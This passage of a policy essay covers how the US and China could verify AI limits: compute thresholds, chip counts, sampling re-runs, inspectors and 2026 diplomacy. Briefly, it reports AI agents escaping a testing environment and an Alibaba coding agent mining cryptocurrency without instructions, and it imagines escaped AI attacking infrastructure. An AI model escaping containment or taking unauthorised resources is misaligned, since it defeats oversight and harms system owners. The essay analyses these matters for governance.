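The training limit is easier to check because large training runs need many chips, which use a lot of power and give off heat. Proposals usually set the limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposals to ban training above thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would also require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> would have stopped it.

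Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts. They fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual for a building that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test with a small sample cannot establish what intelligence agencies can find.

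How useful this is depends on the threshold. The table shows how long a secret training run would take to reach three possible thresholds if each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

| Chips | Power | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
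| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A violator would need roughly 100,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year, and that many would be hard to hide. Exceeding a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> could take a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to check from outside. Better training methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which would push negotiators towards lower thresholds.

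A determined state could also hide a larger site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions putting the data centre underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water or building it inside a power plant. Electricity records would be of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw steady power day and night. Tracing chips is another way to look for hidden sites. Of the roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Much of the rest is probably traceable, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

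Satellites also cannot show what a known data centre is doing. As MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods explains, most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. A large data centre takes many months to build, but its owner could switch it from serving customers to forbidden training within hours. The new model would still exist after the chips returned to permitted work, and the owner could hide copies of it.

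Inspectors would have to count the chips, examine how they are connected and check records of their use. They might not need to read a model's code or weights. A rule that only required states to report large training runs would need similar checks, because inspectors would have to find unreported runs.

### Control over agents in use

Governments have their own reasons to limit AI autonomy at home. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that users must keep the final decision and be able to see what agents do. Developers in sectors such as health care must also register with the government and be ready to recall their products. The government still wants agents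 to reach 70 per cent adoption across major industries by 2027. Other governments could check Chinese companies and still not know whether the army followed the same rules.

A foreign government can test an agent on public sale by buying access and trying to stop it. Such tests would miss agents that nobody sells. Baker and colleagues give large disinformation operations, cyber attacks and unsafe research as examples of how such agents could be used. An agent that attacks a foreign network may leave traces there, but these would seldom show whether its operator could have stopped it.

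A demonstration inside the country would show only that one copy stops on command. According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring a model in use requires knowing about every copy and watching all of them. That may be possible if a few well-guarded data centres hold all the copies, but it is practically impossible if the developer has published the weights, because anyone with enough chips can then run the model. An operator can also turn off record-keeping in the settings and turn it back on before an inspection.

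Checking the records would mean reading at least some of what users ask agents to do. This could reveal a company's planned takeover or new product, or whom an intelligence agency was spying on.

### What else inspectors would find

The draft superintelligence treaty concedes that checking compliance with it could leak sensitive information. The secrets kept alongside what inspectors would check fall into three groups, by the harm a government might fear from their exposure, though some belong in more than one.

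**Commercial secrets** include model weights, training methods and customers' data. The United States would guard these at least as closely as China would, because its companies have the strongest models and the theft of a single file could give away most of the value of an expensive training run. Chinese companies might also fear that inspectors would find evidence of *distillation*, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Stored answers from an American model would be good evidence that the United States could use to justify sanctions. American companies also have awkward records. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

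**Military secrets** would be at risk wherever armed forces or intelligence agencies share a data centre with civilian users. An inspector might learn which satellite images an army was analysing or which foreign networks an agency was trying to enter. Even a short visit could reveal how to sabotage the site's power supply or get past its guards. Both governments would resist such exposure. Weights would also be a military secret if the armed forces used the same model as civilian users.

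The number of chips a country has is both a military and a commercial secret, because it shows how quickly the country could build stronger AI. China has more reason than the United States to hide its total, since American companies announce many of their data centres, while Chinese officials may not want to show how far behind they are. Khrushchev hid his missiles for a similar reason. The origin of the chips is also sensitive, because serial numbers could reveal which ones had reached China in breach of American export controls and help the United States close the route they took. Inspectors checking a training limit would have to verify the number of chips, but they might be able to do so without recording where each one came from.

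**Secrets that protect the regime** include details of its censorship and surveillance systems. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", so the training data and test questions for these services probably show which people and events the party does not want citizens to discuss. Records of conversations could show what citizens ask anyway. Evidence of whom the security services were watching would be the most dangerous to the leadership, especially if the list included senior officials. The United States would also guard its surveillance programmes, but mainly to protect intelligence sources and avoid scandal. Edward Snowden revealed some of them in 2013, which embarrassed President Obama but did not threaten his hold on office.

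The United States would also want to hide most of what China would want to hide in an AI laboratory or data centre. The clearest exceptions are where the chips came from and how political censorship works.

### The four limits compared

The ratings below are reasoned judgements, because no state has yet inspected another's AI under an agreement of this kind. Severity of exposure means the harm a complying government could expect from a check thorough enough to find a breach.

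| Limit | Detection without the other side's help | Severity of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision on force | Very hard before an attack, with some evidence afterwards | Very high: nuclear command, warning times and who can give orders |
| Supervised self-improvement | Very hard for small experiments, easier for large ones | High: code, research plans and training methods |
| Training limit | Fairly easy to find sites above about 10,000 chips, hard to find smaller or concealed ones or to tell what any site is doing | Medium: the number of chips and how their owners use them |
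| Control over agents in use | Possible for products on public sale, very hard for private or military agents | Medium for commercial agents, very high for military and security agencies |

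## Ways to check AI limits while revealing less

Human inspectors checking a limit on AI self-improvement would have to read most of what a rival would want to steal from a laboratory. A machine could in principle read the same records and report only whether the laboratory had complied. Engineers are still building such machines, whereas governments could send inspectors as soon as they agreed to. States can already monitor laboratories from outside, but this detects much less.

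### Inspectors throughout the laboratory

The proposal that would reveal the most comes from AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read but not change staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and they could walk around the premises and question employees. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already log their experiments and record what employees type, so a company would mainly have to give the inspectors accounts on its existing systems. AI agents would search this material and pass possible violations to a person.

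Inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and find out whether those jobs were meant to improve AI. They could also limit how long agents worked alone and make sure that no AI system started a training run by itself. This would let them check supervised self-improvement, which satellites and chip counts reveal little about. No two governments have tried the scheme. It needs no new technology, and AI Frontiers predicts that it would be quick and cheap but gives no figures.

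Its main weakness is that it exposes nearly everything in the building. AI Frontiers replies that inspectors would learn little that a rival did not already know, because staff change jobs and talk, and foreign intelligence services can bribe them or break into the companies' networks. But stealing files is risky and yields only some of them, whereas an inspector would get all of them, with staff on hand to explain them. The reply also covers only trade secrets, while a company's messages may describe work for the army or, in China, instructions from the censors.

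### Counting chips and chip-hours

In Scher and Thiergart's simplest proposal, each government declares which data centres hold its AI chips, and inspectors visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could begin at once if they allowed access. The inspectors would learn how many chips there are and something about the building and its guards, but they would not need to see any code.

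The operator would also keep a register of what the chips do. Inspectors would confirm as much of it as they can, then work out whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 7 million and each chip can perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is below a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, but the same amount of unconfirmed time every month would be enough to exceed the limit in four months.

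Another option is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast connections inside the group and a slow one to everything outside. Text answers to users would fit through the slow connection, but the updates that many groups exchange when they train a model together would not. Suppose the slow connection carries one megabyte a second, which is ample for text. One full update to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take more than two days to send. Scher and Thiergart think that this option needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

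Chips could also help to prove their location. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. An answer within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and video tours of a data centre as relatively invasive. The method depends on keeping the chip's secret key safe.

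Small sites are the main weakness of chip counts. Several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips can train one model together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres as well as large ones. Monitoring known chips also cannot rule out work in secret data centres, as Scher points out.

Switching chips off is a cruder solution. Under the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the model treaty, owners would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Idle chips expose few secrets, but their owners lose the income from them. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects in the blog post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably require such a shutdown.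 With better verification tools, owners could turn the data centres back on.

### Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the computation itself while keeping its contents secret. The method combines simple checking devices with a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard.

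1. Both governments inspect a data centre and fit devices to its network. As data pass through, the devices produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that can later confirm that a copy matches the original but do not reveal what it contains.
2. The operator keeps the data, and the other government receives only the strings.
3. Later, the operator sends the requested data in encrypted form to the neutral data centre. Machines there confirm that the data match the strings, then test whether the work followed the rules.
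4. Only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

To save effort, the machines can re-run only a random sample of the work, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes. They would have no connection to any outside network.

Network devices could show which code and data a company had used, and how much compute. The other government's experts would still learn about the layout of the hardware. Some AI chips already have *confidential computing*, a feature that lets others confirm what a chip ran without seeing the data. It could replace the network devices if both governments trusted the chips.

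Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install the checking devices in as little as several months, and that the whole system would take a few years of serious effort. They give no firm figure for its cost. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI in weapons even then.

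The main weakness is that a successful attack on the neutral data centre could expose several companies' most valuable files at once.

### An example of sampling

Suppose that a company declares a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which occupied 10,000 chips for a month, and divides its record into 10,000 segments. The neutral data centre picks *n* segments at random and re-runs each one from its recorded starting point. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the chance that one pick misses them all is 1 − *f*. The chance of catching at least one false segment in *n* picks is therefore

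$$1-(1-f)^n$$

| Share of segments falsified | 50 samples | 150 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

Re-running 150 segments takes 1.5 per cent of the original computing, so about 150 similar chips could do it in a month. Small falsifications are much harder to catch. If one segment in a thousand is false, the neutral data centre must re-run about 3,000 segments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. This matters less for a training limit, because a small share of the run can hide only a small amount of forbidden training.

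The formula holds only if the company commits to its record before it learns which segments the machines will pick. The machines must also pick independently, with every segment equally likely to be picked.

Re-running must also expose every false segment it reaches. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so re-running an honest segment may not reproduce the record exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check an AI provider's work, therefore accepts results within a set tolerance. If half the false segments fall within that tolerance, 150 samples have only a 78 per cent chance of catching a company that falsified 2 per cent of its segments. A narrower tolerance would catch more, but if it failed even one honest segment in a thousand, an honest company would have a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm over 150 samples.

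Most importantly, *f* covers only the work in the record. A company that declared one training run honestly and ran another on unlisted chips would pass every time. Sampling therefore has to be combined with chip counts and compute accounting.

### Trials in 2026

Small trials of these methods are under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with taps on the network, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

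Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a second trial, involving 16 H100 chips in a working cluster at a government-funded European research institute. The company will try to verify where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared work and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans in advance, and the results will be published even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

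Lucid wants to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. That would be useful, but too imprecise for the strictest limits. If 10,000 chips can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, a developer could hide 10<sup>24</sup> operations within a 10 per cent error, enough for a whole training run at the lowest proposed threshold for a ban.

Lucid Computing says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and nobody has worked out how to scale it up from two servers to 100,000 chips. The company cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms but delays in securing the servers that would re-run the work. Nobody had begun to test re-running against a determined attacker. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor for existing AI chips in under two years,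 but warned that most methods needed years of research. The small size of these trials suggests the warning still applies.

### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to be able to verify compliance by itself so that the system still works if one fails. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that compare power use with declared work. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In 2025 they expected that cheats could get around the technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

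Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Governments would give AI workers a confidential way to report violations, and perhaps a reward. One report might reveal a secret data centre that no device was monitoring. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the reports narrow and out of public view, but a worker who contacts foreigners about a violation could also tell them other secrets.

Whether whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence reveal a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each method has a 40 per cent chance of finding a violation. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 78 per cent. But in a police state, the same security service may watch potential whistleblowers, coach interviewees and hunt for foreign agents. If the three methods therefore always succeed or fail together, the chance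 remains 40 per cent.

An agreement would also have to exempt these reports from espionage laws, and workers would have to trust the exemption. That would be difficult in the United States and much harder in China, where workers could not count on an independent court to protect them. Interviews can also expose the people interviewed, which is one reason Iran kept its nuclear scientists away from inspectors.

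### Watching from outside

Outside monitoring, by satellite and by tracing chips, reveals the least. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the main chip producers to hand over production and sales records, and comparing the totals with the number of chips governments declare. Chinese producers would need to cooperate too, because China makes some of its own AI chips.

A public database could gather much of the open evidence. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The agency's system collects news, research papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. An independent group could build something similar for AI without any government's permission, which Krawec considers feasible in the short term. Compulsory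 lists of the hardware in each data centre are much less feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them.

Sensors around a known data centre can measure power, heat and network traffic, but these measurements give only clues to what the chips are doing. Outside monitoring is most useful for finding large undeclared sites, which devices inside declared sites cannot detect.

None of the proposals does much to verify that a human decides whether to use force. The ratings below are judgements about what each could do if governments allowed it and the technology worked.

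| Check | Human decision on force | Supervised self-improvement | Training limit | Control over agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors throughout companies | Poor, unless they also enter military sites | Good in those companies | Good in those companies | Good in those companies |
| Chip counts and records | Poor | Poor | Good at declared sites | Poor |
| Re-running samples | Poor | Partial, since it cannot judge whether a person understood a change | Good at declared sites | Partial |
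| Whistleblowers and interviews | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Outside monitoring | Poor before an attack | Poor | Partial, mainly for large sites | Poor |

### Who would inspect

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) uses it to examine who did the inspecting. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, as at Votkinsk. International institutions did the inspecting in 4.9 per cent of cases in those treaties and 47.4 per cent in treaties among many states. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

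Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. Large numbers of governments cannot easily organise inspections of one another, and they would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The figures support the first reason better than the second, because they record which inspectors states chose but not whether those states trusted them. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent choices, since several may come from one treaty.

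Governments hesitate to demand an inspection of a state with a powerful protector. Whistleblowers and satellites cannot solve this problem, but a neutral inspectorate still could. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to demand one. This would also stop rivals from using accusations to get into sites of their choice, although false alarms would cause some needless inspections.

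Using a neutral inspection body eases the fear of spying only if its inspectors are independent. The United States used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence work. The IAEA gives governments some protection by letting them reject individual inspectors, but in 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the most experienced ones. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that a government will accept inspections, and it isn't always necessary. China rejected the WHO's proposed laboratory audits but accepted an American regulator's inspections of company auditors.

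Recruiting independent experts would be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying two hundred inspectors as much as those engineers would cost $100 million to $600 million a year. Governments could afford that, but many of the best candidates would have worked for the companies they were inspecting.

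An agreement between only the United States and China could work without a new institution. The two countries' own experts could examine the equipment at the jointly trusted data centre, while its machines kept the data hidden from both sides.

### Whether a closed regime would trust the equipment

A closed regime may distrust this equipment as much as a foreign inspector. A device on the network handles the data the regime wants to protect, and a hidden function could copy some of it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents location checks as a way to enforce American export controls and to prepare for wider AI agreements. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that the United States would use an agreement to enforce its own sanctions.

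Some designs would also give outsiders power over the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator regularly renews their licence. If a foreign body issued the licences, it could shut down part of a country's AI. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would reduce that danger, but a ruler who expects the other parties to side against him would still object.

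Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments design and build the checking devices together. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced AI chip without destroying it. The checking devices can be much simpler, so both governments could watch them being made in an older type of chip factory. They could also take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If 2 per cent of the devices contained a hidden change that experts always recognised, a sample of 150 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a spy might need only one altered device in the right place, which a random sample could easily miss.

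Other designs reduce how much hardware each side has to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that records the traffic into and out of a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that separates the powerful machines that re-run work from the small devices that control what information leaves, so engineers would have much less to check for leaks.

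Rivals have worked together on such tools before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's nuclear test sites to compare ways of measuring explosions. Amodo cites this work as a model for AI. Two years later, both governments ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions, with new rules for checking compliance. But measuring the force of an explosion reveals far less than measuring the traffic inside a data centre, and relations between the two countries were improving quickly at the time.

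China would have more reason to trust the equipment if its own engineers helped design it from the start and could reject any part they did not understand. But joint design may reassure the weaker side less than the stronger one, since the weaker side's engineers might fear that their rivals knew a trick they had missed. It also cannot guarantee that the people who guard the neutral data centre will stay loyal to both governments.

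In November 2026, twelve researchers from China and Western countries published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, through the Safe AI Forum. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both would trust. They say practical arrangements will require more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities. Joint research of this kind would not require either government to open a data centre to inspectors, so a government worried only about its secrets would have little reason to refuse it.

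## Whether rulers who want controllable AI would accept checks

A ruler who wants AI under his control can order this at home without a treaty or inspectors. He gains from an international agreement only if another country's AI could harm him and the agreement would make that less likely. If he sees no such danger, he will probably refuse even the least intrusive inspection, because he would get nothing in return.

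### What an agreement offers him

If an AI system in California escaped its developers, or criminals stole it, it could attack Chinese banks or power grids however well China supervised its own laboratories. A ruler who fears such an attack has something to gain from limits on his rival's AI. He has much less to gain if he trusts his own cyber defences, though he may still want an agreement that slows down a rival who is ahead.

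Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler puts the chance of serious harm from a rival's AI over the next ten years at 10 per cent, and counts that harm as a loss of 1,000. An agreement that halves the chance is worth 50 to him. If he loses 20 by limiting his own AI, he should accept checks as long as he expects to lose less than 30 from the secrets they expose. But if he puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent, the agreement is worth only 10. That is less than he loses by limiting his AI, so he will refuse even if the checks expose nothing.

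Chinese officials see American AI as a danger, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an unsigned article that ChinaTechNews reposted. Chen Yixin, who runs China's intelligence service, wrote in September 2026 that "hostile forces" were using AI-generated content to spread political rumours and that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. That month a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its AI agents had escaped their testing environment.

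Chen mostly feared that people would use AI against China, and his remedies were mostly domestic. He promised better tools for assessing risks and more guidelines, along with cooperation abroad, especially with poorer countries. He did not mention talks with the United States. China has had accidents of its own, such as a coding agent at the e-commerce company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. A government can deal with such accidents by supervising its own companies more closely.

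### Managing without inspectors

The pessimistic argument assumes that national technical means cannot check a limit on AI autonomy. One objection is that some limits hardly need checking because neither side wants to break them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a closed deal holds however poor the monitoring, as long as cheating would cost more than its expected gain. Xi and Biden's 2024 promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans may therefore hold without inspectors. Satellites also have a good chance of finding the huge data centres that a developer would need to break a high limit on training.

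A leader who values control may still have reasons to give some of it away. A ruler who fears a surprise attack wants to be sure of retaliation, and a machine can retaliate after he is dead. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a deep bunker launch the country's missiles if an attack killed its leaders. The designers had considered leaving out the officers too, but decided against it. Speed is another reason to give up control, because in a battle between drones, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

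Governments would also be strongly tempted to secretly break limits on AI that improves itself, because doing so could put them ahead and much of the research needs only a handful of chips. The first premise is therefore sound for self-improvement and for weapons in combat, but weaker for very large training runs and for nuclear launch in peacetime.

### Whose secrets are at risk

The next premise is that adequate checks expose other secrets. Engineers may be able to avoid this with machines that examine the work and report only whether it follows the rules, but they have tested such machines only on a small scale. The American and Chinese governments are also suspicious of much less intrusive contact. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended AI talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's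 advances and vulnerabilities. American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials. Governments that treat talks as a chance to gather intelligence are unlikely to expect a device in a data centre to be harmless. But they continue to meet, so the risk of exposure does not always lead them to refuse.

The third premise, that closed regimes have more to lose from exposure, may be wrong for AI technology. America may have more to lose, because its companies have the strongest models. Some Chinese secrets may also have leaked already. In September, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its Claude model to collect the answers as training data. It said that some of these users, from China's armed forces and defence companies, had typed in sensitive surveillance data and weapons plans.

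If Anthropic was right, the Chinese state had failed to keep military secrets from an American company. The third premise still holds for political secrets, and for military information that the United States would publish but China would keep secret. But it doesn't reliably predict which government would refuse checks first.

### What the two governments did in 2026

The last premise is that an authoritarian government would lose more from the checks than it would gain from limiting AI autonomy. The 2026 exchanges between China and the United States make it easier to judge how much each values such limits.

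Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in mid-May to open government talks on AI, which the two countries had not held since 2024. The Chinese foreign ministry did not say what the talks would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". This aim suits both governments, because each can act against terrorists and criminals without letting the other see its laboratories. Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

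By then relations had worsened. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. China's commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

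Amodei had given the ministry grounds for suspicion, since the same essay urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation.

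But Amodei was speaking for himself, and Trump rejected the slowdown as well. "We're leading China in AI", Trump said, adding that "whoever wins AI wins". China was therefore turning down a company executive's proposal that would have left it behind. The American government has not offered equal limits, and China might respond differently if it did.

The first AI talks were part of a round of trade negotiations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials had hoped for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. The Chinese summary of the visit, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but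 does not mention a working group.

In its own version, the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, and neither mentions verification. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

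The incident channel requires less openness than any arms control inspection, because each government will decide what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

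A warning could still be very useful if, for example, an escaped AI system attacked Chinese computers and Beijing would otherwise mistake it for an American attack. But the country where the accident happened would have to admit it quickly, and Soviet officials were slow to do that after Chernobyl. The other country would also have to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

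It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 11 November Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that the United States had begun a new round of AI dialogue with China. But EconoTimes on 17 November and a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) on 24 November both described the talks as still to come. The governments may have met quietly at the end of the month, or they may have counted the discussion between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November as the session.

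Most of what the public knows about the Shenzhen understanding comes from Bessent, who described it in two ways on American television the next day. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", as Reuters reported. The first description would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

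The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or verification, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view rather than an agreement between the two leaders. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. But if China later gave a weapon more autonomy, the United States would have no agreed text to cite.

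### American resistance

The Trump administration has opposed international rules on AI more openly than China has. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The day before, however, Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

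Bessent took a similar position after Shenzhen. He said competition with China would not affect the understanding on military AI, but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that relies on being ahead will be reluctant to accept limits on training or self-improvement, whatever it thinks about inspectors.

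China, by contrast, wants international rules but objects to the United States writing them. In July it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries, and China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, complained about closed and exclusive groups, according to China News Service.

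Neither government proposed inspections in 2026, so neither had to accept or refuse them. The year's exchanges therefore do not establish whether the last premise is true. They do show that both governments were willing to support human control when it required almost no concessions, but were unwilling to give up much to secure it.

### Chinese views on loss of control and on checking

Chinese officials have mostly kept to general principles. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, said that the two countries should race each other towards safety and "check brakes before setting off", but he did not say who should do the checking.

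Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has been more specific. He told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement, which is very close to the limit on self-improvement discussed earlier. But Xue is an adviser and cannot commit the government. He was also describing how developers should behave, and did not propose that foreigners should check that they comply.

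China's university scholars can be franker. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons by adding "red lines" that both governments accept and detailed methods for assessing risk. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Under his approach, each government would at least know what it had promised, and negotiators would need to know that before they could design a check.

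Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai came closest to discussing checks. She supported exchanges on reporting accidents and on methods of testing models, if they are mutual. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. This leaves room for checks that both countries design and undergo, though she did not propose any. Cai also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange, a position that would make it difficult to inspect commercial data centres.

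Jiang Tianjiao, also at Fudan, was the most doubtful. Before the September summit, he said in comments for the reposted article that he was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two governments might each take steps of their own and perhaps share more information, but that further agreement "might also need some accident or crisis". The incident channel went slightly further than he had predicted.

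All these scholars work in a country that restricts public criticism of the leadership, so their silence about inspection may mean only that nobody has told them the subject is safe. American officials have similar trouble reading Chinese negotiators. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier AI talks, complained that the Chinese approach was heavily "scripted". Several Chinese agencies also share responsibility for AI, so American officials may not know which one could authorise an inspection. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party may set up a central group on AI. Such a group, probably under Xi, could overrule an agency that wanted to keep its data centres closed to inspectors.

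### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

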